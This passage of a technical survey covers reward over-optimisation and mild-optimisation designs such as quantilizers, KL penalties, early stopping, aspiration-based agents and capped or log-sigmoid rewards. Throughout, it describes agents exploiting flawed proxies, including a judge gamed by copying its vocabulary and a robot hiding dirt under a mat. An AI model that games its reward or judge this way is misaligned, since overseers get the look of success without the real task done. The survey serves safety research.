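A cap can then only lower the expected true value. If both variances are 1, accepting any output that scores at least 2 gives an average true value of 1.32, and adding an upper limit of 4 lowers it to 1.29. The loss is much larger when the alternative is strong optimisation. Taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs gives an average true value of about 2.29, while any policy restricted to scores below 4 has an expected true value below 2.

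Gao and colleagues call this kind of error "regressional Goodhart", using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. It can't make the true score fall, so they attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to "extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

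A score of 10 therefore almost certainly comes from an exploit in one example, but is a reason for optimism in the other. A designer can't tell which case applies from the score alone, and needs to know something about how the proxy's errors are distributed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces much of the difference to the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Normal distributions have light tails, while financial returns are a well-known example of heavy ones.

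Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts only outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold, which they note could model a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. If the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter tail, the expected true value instead returns to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises, because nearly all outputs that pass a very high threshold do so through a huge error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

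A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation. Suppose the probability that the proxy's error exceeds a large number t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy that produces errors above a million once in every 10,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy score by more than 100. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.003. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 95. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards a policy can reach any average proxy score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They don't claim that training will find such a policy, and think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to produce a different one.

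Limiting the reward for each output removes the heavy tail, but limiting the average reward can make matters worse. Once raising the average further brings little benefit, the agent does best by reducing its divergence from the reference policy, and rare exploits with enormous rewards keep the average up with the least divergence. A target range for the average can have the same effect. In the example with exploits scoring 10, an agent that must bring its average proxy score to 2 can produce exploits 20% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.43. Improving its ordinary outputs until they average 2 would take a divergence of about 2, so an agent that tries to stay close to its reference policy would choose the exploits.

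Bounding individual rewards also causes problems when large values reflect real differences in outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its profits were clipped, its reward would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1 without serious trouble.

To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of answers would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and other reward models may behave differently.

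If tails are light and errors are independent, over-optimisation shouldn't happen, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true value. In their illustration, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and no tail is heavy. But as the minimum proxy score rises, more of the accepted outputs are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The average true value of accepted outputs is 0.74 with a minimum score of 1, 0.57 with a minimum of 2, and 0.34 with a minimum of 3. An upper bound helps a little here, since accepting only scores from 1 to 3 gives an average of 0.80.

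### Early stopping and the path of training

Over-optimisation can also occur when a proxy has no random error but weights parts of a task wrongly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They generated pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and mixtures of the two as proxies, and trained with gradually increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

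Their explanation is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, as the previous section described. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat sides. Inside the solid, training can move the policy straight in the direction that most increases the proxy reward. This usually raises the true reward too, as long as the two rewards point in broadly similar directions. When the policy reaches a side, it has to change direction and follow that side, which may lower the true reward.

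Suppose a cleaning robot has one hour to divide between open floor and the space under the furniture. The proxy gives 2 points for a full hour on open floor and 1 for a full hour under the furniture, while the true values are reversed. Starting from doing nothing, training that follows the proxy's steepest increase adds two minutes on open floor for every minute under the furniture. Both scores rise until the hour is full, with 40 minutes on open floor and 20 under the furniture, giving a proxy score of 1.67 and a true score of 1.33. After that, the robot can raise the proxy score only by moving time from the furniture to open floor. It ends with all 60 minutes on open floor, a proxy score of 2 and a true score of 1.

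Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward. For the robot, the best stopping point is where the hour fills up, but the true score there is still below the 2 it would get by spending the whole hour under the furniture. In environments where the true reward never falls, stopping early reduces performance with no benefit.

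Early stopping also differs from accepting any policy that reaches the right score. A robot that spends 50 minutes on open floor and idles for the other 10 also scores 1.67 on the proxy, but its true score is only 0.83. Stopping training at 1.67 works better because of the path training took to reach that score.

### Errors in common outputs

The arguments for stopping early assume that a little optimisation does some good. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an exact numerical model in which this can fail. A system has five possible outputs, and two proxies score them differently:

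| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e. When best-of-n sampling optimises this proxy, the average true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the sampling increasingly selects output e. A version with a penalty for divergence, which Wahi uses to represent flexible training, peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. A third method, which roughly models changing a prompt, ends at 0.60 because it can shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, so it can't concentrate on output e.

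Stopping early helps with proxy A, and so does a band. Drawing at random from outputs that score between 0.75 and 0.85 always gives output c, the best of the five. With a threshold of 0.75 and no upper bound, the average true reward is 0.79.

Proxy B's large error is on output a, which is worthless but makes up half of what the system already produces. Optimising proxy B by any amount lowers the true reward, because the two are negatively correlated across the outputs the system already tends to produce. Even choosing the better of two samples by proxy B cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Limiting the change to the prompt doesn't help, since that method ends at about 0.04.

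A threshold of 0.75 on proxy B is also worse than doing nothing, with an average true reward of 0.22. An upper bound just below 0.90 would exclude output a and leave c, but a designer would have little reason to choose it, because half of all ordinary outputs score 0.90 and so the score doesn't look implausible. The proxy itself needs to be corrected, which requires someone to check its scores on ordinary outputs against an independent measure of quality.

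Wahi also gives a bound on how much harm a limit on divergence can allow. If the proxy's error on any output lies within an interval of width w, then optimisation can increase the average error by at most

w · √(KL / 2)

With w equal to 1 and a divergence of 0.02, optimisation can increase the error by at most 0.1. But proxy B overstates the average reward by 0.44 before any optimisation, and keeping the system close to its starting point does not remove that error.

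The model has only five outputs and Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, so his results don't establish how often real proxies resemble B. He describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task. An 80% pass rate is plausible for a good prompt, so an upper bound meant to exclude implausible scores probably wouldn't have excluded it.

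### Limits on very capable agents

The case for limiting optimisation is strongest if future agents become much better at finding extreme outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that know their environment well and pursue a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In the paper's model, causing a disaster takes skill, so an agent that acts at random is harmless, while one that skilfully maximises a slightly wrong objective can produce much worse outcomes.

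They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid this:

information ≥ (1 / p) · D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer's proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any given one. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to identify millions or billions of them. They conclude that no designer could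 supply that much information.

This estimate is less secure than the theorem. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective gives a value of about 0.01 by the theorem's measure, and p is one in a million. The theorem then requires only about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or p is far smaller. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the designer generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real preferences have far more structure, and reward models depend on that structure.

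Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Optimisation pressure is the weight on the proxy relative to a KL penalty for leaving those policies. The theorem supports limiting optimisation, but it doesn't give designers a way to find the right proxy or level of pressure. Marklund and colleagues name regularisation towards a base policy and early stopping as practical methods, and acknowledge that both also limit how much good the agent can do.

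A target range doesn't automatically limit capability in this way. A reward of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it is still a fixed objective over outcomes. The main theorem allows ties, assuming the agent breaks them by a fixed rule unrelated to what the designer wants. Under the theorem's conditions, a highly capable agent with this reward can cause a catastrophe just as a maximiser of an ordinary score can. The agent in the exploit example did well partly because it drew its outputs at random from ordinary behaviour, which the range itself did not require.

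## Choosing among the policies that a range permits

The agent in the exploit example drew its outputs at random from ordinary behaviour, but another agent with the same range could have chosen differently. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, pictures all possible policies, including random ones, as a solid in a space of many dimensions. A maximisation goal typically leaves one point of the solid, or a few nearly equivalent ones. Requiring the expected total to equal a single number leaves a slice through the solid, and requiring it to fall within an interval leaves a slab.

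A range can permit both careful and reckless policies, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among them. Without such a rule, the choice depends on details of the search or training algorithm that nobody picked with safety in mind.

### One threshold, three results

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example that shows how much the selection rule matters. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

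| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which C scores perfectly. Before optimisation, average acceptability is 0.743, and the proxy looks trustworthy because it correctly ranks A above B and the model hardly ever produces C. But Gans shows that strong optimisation makes the model produce C almost every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.40.

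Suppose the designer instead accepts any output with a proxy score of at least 0.60. A and C pass. If the agent chooses between them in proportion to their base probabilities, it picks A 96% of the time and the average acceptability is 0.88. If it picks each with equal probability, the average is 0.65. If it always picks the one with the higher proxy score, the average is 0.40. The first rule improves on the original model's average and the other two lower it, although all three use the same proxy and threshold.

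The base-probability rule also does slightly better here than maximising the proxy with a KL penalty, which reaches at most about 0.86 at any penalty strength. An upper bound of 0.63 would exclude C, but C's score of 0.64 doesn't look suspicious next to 0.62.

The rule an agent uses to choose among acceptable actions can be easy to overlook. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study agents that choose repeatedly among actions whose chances of giving a reward are unknown. In their version of ordinary satisficing, the agent tries actions at random until at least one has an average reward above its aspiration level, and from then on takes the action with the highest average. This agent stops exploring early, but it still maximises over what it has found.

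Their own agent prefers actions that it has tested more. It gives each action the score

n · (E − R)

where n is the number of times it has tried the action, E is the average reward so far and R is the aspiration level. With R at 0.3, an action that has averaged 0.4 over seven tries scores 0.7, and one that has averaged 0.6 over two tries scores 0.6, so the agent takes the first. If every action falls short of R, the same formula tends to favour actions with few tries, which may still turn out to be good enough. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on actions whose true chance of paying out exceeds R, as long as some exist.

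This protects the agent from being misled by lucky streaks, but not from a reward that is consistently wrong. An exploit that yields reward every time would soon become the best-tested action.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer uses the rule that did best in Gans's example. Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and presented the idea at a workshop in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it, the designer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, which in practice means by the proxy, and draws at random from the top share q of the distribution:

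Q(a) = γ(a) / q for actions in the top share, and 0 for the rest

If an action straddles the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left over. When q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

The threshold of 0.60 in Gans's example corresponds to q = 0.51, because A and C together make up 51% of the base distribution. Other values of q give the usual rise and fall:

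| q | Chance of output C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Taylor's main result limits the harm. Let c(a) be the cost of action a in some respect that the proxy leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Since a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ,

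E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in a million of a human trader's orders sets off a market crash that costs other people $1 billion. The expected cost is $1,000 per order, so a 0.1-quantilizer based on that trader's behaviour has an expected cost of at most $10,000 per order. If crashes were profitable, a maximiser could cause one with every order.

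No strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If the entire cost falls on a single action, the guarantee requires that the agent take that action with at most 1/q times its probability under γ. Since the designer doesn't know where the cost falls, the same limit has to apply to every action. The agent then maximizes expected utility by giving each action its maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

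The argument extends to any target range. If an agent draws from the base distribution and keeps only results within the range, its expected harm is at most 1/p times that of the base distribution, where p is the proportion of draws that pass. A designer can estimate p by running the base policy and counting how many outputs pass. A range that 40% of ordinary outputs meet can multiply hidden harm by at most 2.5, while a range that one output in 10,000 meets could multiply it by 10,000. The agent also needs 1/p draws on average to find an acceptable output, so meeting a demanding range this way takes a lot of computation as well as being risky.

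The bound describes the worst case and is often loose. In the exploit example, about 2.2% of outputs scored between 2 and 4, so the bound would allow harm to rise about 44-fold, even though none of those outputs was an exploit.

A designer who distrusts the highest proxy scores can exclude the outputs that get them. In the same example, drawing from the top tenth of outputs by proxy score gives an average true value of 1.62, and one draw in ten is an exploit. Drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles avoids the exploits but lowers the average to 1.36. The example assumed that exploits are worthless but harmless, so the top tenth is the better choice there. The lower band is better if each exploit does more than about 2.6 units of harm.

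Quantilizers also address an old objection to satisficing, that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Delegating to a maximiser is usually an effective way to clear a threshold, and a plain satisficer has no reason to avoid it. A quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in its base distribution. If people would hand the task to a maximiser in one case in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer based on human behaviour would do so in at most one case in 100,000.

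*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a similar rule for an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If 300 states truly have high rewards and three others only appear to, the agent ends up in one of those three about 1% of the time. A maximiser always ends up in one of them if the false rewards are the highest. The paper proves that the average loss approaches zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the total. It also shows that two common ways of adding randomness don't provide a comparable guarantee. One makes options smoothly more likely as their observed reward rises, and the other takes the option with the highest observed reward except for an occasional random choice.

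This agent gives every passing state an equal chance. That approach worked badly in Gans's example, where one of the two passing outputs was bad, but here only three of the 303 passing states are bad.

### What the base distribution has to provide

A quantilizer multiplies the risks of its base distribution, so its safety depends on that distribution. A tenfold increase may be tolerable if the original risk is one in a million, but not if it is one in twenty. Quantilization therefore has to assume that failures missing from the reward function are rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. It adds that nothing can guarantee good performance without an assumption of this kind.

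The assumption can fail, as it does in Wahi's model with five outputs, where proxy B gave a high score to a worthless output that made up half of the system's ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 would produce that output every time. The cost bound still holds, but it allows a high cost because the base cost was already high.

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a quantilizer as picking from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. This must be true of the actions' probabilities, not just their number. Suppose output C in Gans's example comes in nine wordings. An agent that gives every passing output an equal chance picks some version of C nine times out of ten, and its average acceptability falls from 0.65 to 0.45. An agent that uses base probabilities still averages 0.88, because the nine wordings share C's original 2% probability. A long list of possible actions is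 therefore a poor substitute for data on how often people take them.

The base distribution also limits what the agent can accomplish. If people solve a problem in one attempt in a million, a quantilizer that solves it every time needs a q of at most one in a million, and the bound on harm then allows a million times the ordinary amount. Quantilizers are best suited to tasks that the base policy already does well fairly often. They are much less useful for tasks well beyond human ability, where some of the worries about strong optimisation are greatest.

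Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time. The person causes the disaster with a probability of one in 10 billion. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step may take each action 10% of the time, or ten times as often as the person. The probability of disaster then rises to one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the person's.

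Quantilizing once, over complete policies, would keep the factor at ten. But as SatisfIA points out, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so searching a large part of them soon becomes impossible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gets around this in finite environments with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It generalises the case of repeated games in which the costs are assumed to be independent. Quantilizing over many steps therefore need not be much harder to compute than ordinary optimisation, if the independence assumption is acceptable.

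### Steering an expected total into a range

A quantilizer still selects for higher scores. Dima, Heitzig and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy meeting a given aspiration set (the acceptable expected totals) without treating higher values of any measure as better.

An agent could meet any feasible expected total by tossing a weighted coin between the policies with the highest and lowest totals, as the heating controller did with 0 and 40 degrees. SatisfIA warns that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might toss such a coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore searches for intermediate actions and adjusts its target as events unfold.

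With a single measure, the agent first works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state. These totals are the limits of the state's feasible range. The agent also calculates a feasible range for each action in each state. If the aspiration lies within the starting state's feasible range, the agent can meet it. If the aspiration and that range don't overlap, the agent can tell before it acts that the instruction is impossible.

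Suppose the aspiration is [4.5, 5.5] and two actions are available. The first has a feasible range of [0, 4], so even the best behaviour afterwards would fall short. The second has a feasible range of [6, 10], so even the lowest total would be too high. The agent moves the aspiration down until it fits the first action, which gives [3, 4], and up until it fits the second, which gives [6, 7]. Taking each action with a probability of one-half then gives

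½ · [3, 4] + ½ · [6, 7] = [4.5, 5.5]

The agent draws one of the actions and remembers the aspiration that goes with it.

Next it has to allow for chance in the environment. Suppose the agent has drawn the second action, which adds 2 to the total at once and leads with equal probability to one of two states. Their feasible ranges for the rest of the task are [2, 6] and [6, 10]. The midpoint of the current aspiration, 6.5, lies one-eighth of the way from 6 to 10, so the agent takes the point one-eighth of the way along each state's range, 2.5 or 6.5. It centres the new aspiration there, which gives [2, 3] in one state and [6, 7] in the other. This preserves the expected total, because

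2 + ½ · [2, 3] + ½ · [6, 7] = [6, 7]

The agent observes which state it has reached, adopts the matching aspiration and repeats the procedure until the task ends. If an aspiration is too wide to fit the next feasible range, the agent shrinks it.

In many tasks, at least one action has a feasible range that contains the whole aspiration. The agent can then take that action with certainty and carry the aspiration over unchanged. In general, the agent freely chooses one candidate from all the available actions. If that candidate would push the total too high or too low, the agent adds other actions to compensate, and gives the first candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows. A designer can add safety rules to guide the free choice.

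As the agent acts, a threshold can turn into a band that excludes the maximum. Suppose the agent needs an expected total of at least 8, and the highest possible is 10, so its aspiration is [8, 10]. It takes an action with a feasible range of [2, 10], which leads with equal probability to a state with a range of [0, 12] or one with a range of [4, 8]. In the first state, the new aspiration is [9.5, 11.5], so the agent cannot aim for the maximum of 12, although an ordinary satisficer could. In the second, the aspiration has to shrink from [6.5, 8.5] to [7, 8].

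With several measures, the feasible ranges become convex shapes with many sides, which are awkward to compute. Dima and colleagues replace each one with a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. The simpler shape has one more corner than there are measures, and each corner marks the expected totals of one policy. The algorithm has to find corners that surround an acceptable point. They couldn't prove how long this search takes, but they tested it in 1,000 simulated environments for each number of measures from one to eight. The average number of policies the search had to try was less than twice the number of measures plus one. Once the algorithm has the corners, preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states.

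They prove that the agent meets any feasible aspiration if the environment is finite, the agent knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each state, and it never returns to an earlier state. The last condition is mild for tasks with a time limit, because adding a clock to the state guarantees it. Exact knowledge is a much stronger assumption, and if the agent's model of the world is wrong, the totals can be wrong too.

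The proof also takes the measures as given. Dima and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, and their guarantee doesn't rule it out. If the cleaning robot has an aspiration of [7.5, 8.5] for the number of dirt patches its camera no longer detects, it could still cover eight patches with a small mat instead of cleaning them.

### Learning a policy that meets an aspiration

Most agents don't have an exact model of their environment and have to learn from experience. Dima and colleagues compare their method with *Reinforcement learning with convex constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019), which uses reinforcement learning to find a policy whose expected discounted results lie within a convex set. It guarantees only that the results will be within a certain distance of the set after a given number of rounds of learning. According to Dima and colleagues, an error below ε appears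 to require up to the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error can take four times as many.

Dima and colleagues' own algorithm might need far fewer rounds. An agent could use standard reinforcement learning to estimate the policies at the corners, and if the pattern in the simulations holds, two measures would require about five rounds. But this compares a conjecture about average cases with an upper limit for the other method, and neither figure accounts for how long each round would take in a complex environment. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results, for a single measure, which suggest that the learning version is viable.

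SatisfIA had started with reinforcement learning. Heitzig and a colleague modified existing learning algorithms to pursue aspirations, but ran into problems that had more to do with the learning than with the aspirations. Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model, which the team thought worked much better. This was a sensible way to study aspirations separately, but it left out the difficulty of learning, which any practical system would face.

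The project also had a principled reason to keep learning out of the rule for choosing actions. One of its working hypotheses is that designers must hard-code this rule, so that they know its properties in advance, and confine learning to the agent's model of the world. This excludes systems in which a single trained network chooses the actions, such as a language model agent. A developer of such a system could still use the idea of an aspiration, but the proof would not apply.

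The closest known design, according to SatisfIA, is the decision transformer, which does rely on learning. This network learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that the user requests. The user can request a moderate total instead of the highest one. The network then chooses among the suitable policies largely according to how the agents in the recordings achieved similar totals, so the training data acts much like a quantilizer's base distribution. If most high totals in the recordings came from exploits, requesting a high total would tend to produce exploits.

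### Safety criteria for the remaining choice

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for the agent's free choice of action, including the low variance mentioned earlier. SatisfIA gives the example of a shopper who can buy at most one apple a day for two days and aspires to an expected total of one. The basic algorithm may toss a coin on both days, which gives the shopper a 25% chance of ending up with no apples and a 25% chance of two. Buying an apple on the first day and none on the second would guarantee a total of one.

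Other criteria concern side effects and power. The agent can favour actions that a default policy, perhaps learned from people, would also be likely to take. It can try to leave the world close to how it found it. Or it can avoid states with a high "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. Its value in state s is

H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a)

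where the sum runs over the available actions and H(s, a) is the corresponding value after action a. If every action has a certain result, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action open to the agent. A robot with one decision left and two options has a value of 0.69. If it stands at a control panel with 1,000 settings, the value is 6.9. An agent that avoids high values tends to stay away from control panels it doesn't need, so a fault in its software has less opportunity to cause damage.

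These criteria reintroduce the problem of reward hacking. Each is a proxy for safety, and an agent may minimise it in a way that defeats its purpose.

In an example from the SatisfIA project, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. To discourage extreme actions, the project first penalised aspirations near the edge of the feasible range. An agent that minimised this penalty harvested the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days, because this moved its remaining target towards the middle of the range. The project then penalised large daily changes instead. The agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and had to harvest the maximum on the last two. With the two penalties added together, it harvested six apples on the first day, then four, then two.

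Each penalty looked only one step ahead, and SatisfIA blames this for most of the trouble. Criteria such as disordering potential take later steps into account. But the project doesn't assume that better criteria will solve the problem, because any combined measure of safety may leave something out. Its answer is to avoid strict minimisation and use soft random selection, in which better-scoring actions are only more likely:

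P(a) ∝ exp(−β Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a))

Here gⱼ(a) is the penalty on action a under criterion j, αⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and β sets how strongly the penalties influence the choice. A designer who doesn't know how large β should be can instead set the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. Suppose three actions have total penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1, and the designer sets this ratio at 10. The agent takes them with probabilities of about 53%, 42% and 5%. A strict minimiser would always take the first, even though a difference of 0.1 may be well within the error of the criteria. If the first action has a hidden flaw, an agent using soft selection takes it only about half as often as a strict minimiser would.

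Dima and colleagues defend this by analogy with quantilizers, arguing that a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". The analogy can be made exact. If no candidate is more than k times as likely as any other, and a fraction f of the candidates is harmful, the probability of choosing a harmful one is at most

k f / (k f + 1 − f)

If k is 10 and 1% of the candidates are harmful, the bound is about 9%. It rises to 81% if 30% are harmful. Soft selection therefore protects the agent only if nearly all the candidates are safe. It also counts candidates equally instead of weighting them by how people behave, so several versions of one dangerous action would weaken the protection, as the nine wordings of output C did for a uniform choice. The bound covers only a single choice, so the risk can build up over a long task.

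Randomness has its own drawbacks when a task needs precision. An agent carrying a full glass across a room gains nothing from varying its grip. SatisfIA acknowledges that it prefers random choice partly because many of its members have the intuition that randomness tends to make agents safer.

The project also suggests using the criteria as filters. The agent discards every candidate whose penalty on one criterion exceeds a limit, filters the rest by the next criterion in the same way, and makes a soft random choice among those left according to the last criterion. Like other separate thresholds, the filters rule out trade-offs between criteria, but the designer has to decide how strict to make them. Limits that are too loose exclude few candidates, while limits that are too tight may leave only one or two, in which case the random choice gives almost no protection.

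## Reward functions that level off or penalise values outside a range

A language model's output usually comes from a single trained network, with no planning step in which a designer could filter candidate actions or choose softly among them, as SatisfIA proposes. The simplest way to give such a model an acceptable range is to keep maximising reward but change the reward function so that the reward stops rising, or starts to fall, once a measure passes a chosen point.

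### Caps, band penalties and sigmoids

Let r be a proxy score. A cap replaces it with

min(r, c)

which equals r up to c and stays at c from there on. A band penalty is zero inside a range [a, b] and grows with the distance outside it:

−k · max(0, a − r, r − b)

Here k is the penalty per unit. A sigmoid levels off gradually:

σ(r − r₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₀ − r))

This is the same function that turns differences between scores into probabilities when developers train a reward model. It equals 0.5 at r₀, where it is also steepest, and approaches 1 as r grows. With c at 2, a band of [0, 2], k at 1 and r₀ at 0, the three shapes give these rewards:

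| Proxy score | Cap | Band penalty | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2 | −8 | 0.99995 |

Only the band penalty rewards a score of 10 less than a score of 2. The cap rewards them equally, and the sigmoid still gives 10 the highest reward, by a very small margin. The band penalty is therefore the strongest of the three against exploits with implausibly high scores, like those in the earlier example.

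A band penalty discourages leaving the range but does not forbid it. If a delivery robot loses 2 points for each kilometre per hour above its permitted speeds but earns 3 points for the time it saves, it will speed. The designer has to guess a penalty weight k that is large enough to prevent this, or use a weight that adapts during training, which the next section covers.

A cap does more when the designer combines it with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the expected shaped reward u minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer y the probability

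π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/β)

All answers above the cap have the same u, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference policy π₀. This is the selection rule that worked best in Gans's example, where the bad output C scored 0.64 and the good output A scored 0.62. With β close to zero, maximising the raw score produces C almost every time, but with a cap at 0.60 the same procedure chooses between A and C by their base probabilities, which strongly favour A. In theory, a cap and a weak KL penalty therefore turn an ordinary maximiser into something close to a quantilizer. The result depends heavily on where the cap is set, though. A cap at 0.63 would leave C ahead by 0.01, and with β close enough to zero the procedure would still produce C almost every time.

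A sigmoid always gives different scores different rewards, so whether it has effectively levelled off depends on β. Raising a score from 4 to 10 adds only 0.018 to the sigmoid in the table, but with β at 0.005 that still multiplies the answer's relative probability by about 36. The raw scores would multiply it by e¹²⁰⁰, so the sigmoid removes nearly all of the pressure towards higher scores.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

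Comparisons between answers show which one people prefer, but not how much a further gain is worth once an answer is already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a shape for the reward from a definition of the goal. They wanted the trained model to answer as the reference policy would if one kept only its "good" answers, with a setting for how strongly to favour them. Comparing this goal with the formula for π* shows that u should be the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good. If "good" means that people would prefer the answer to some reference answer with score r_ref, then

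u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Well below the reference, u is roughly r − r_ref, so improving a poor answer raises u almost as much as it raises r. Above the reference, u approaches zero and further improvement adds almost nothing. In Wang and colleagues' example, people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β at 1, using the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, compared with the reference policy. Using the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

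The reference score has to suit the prompt, because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues based it on variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the answers' scores. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using the raw scores.

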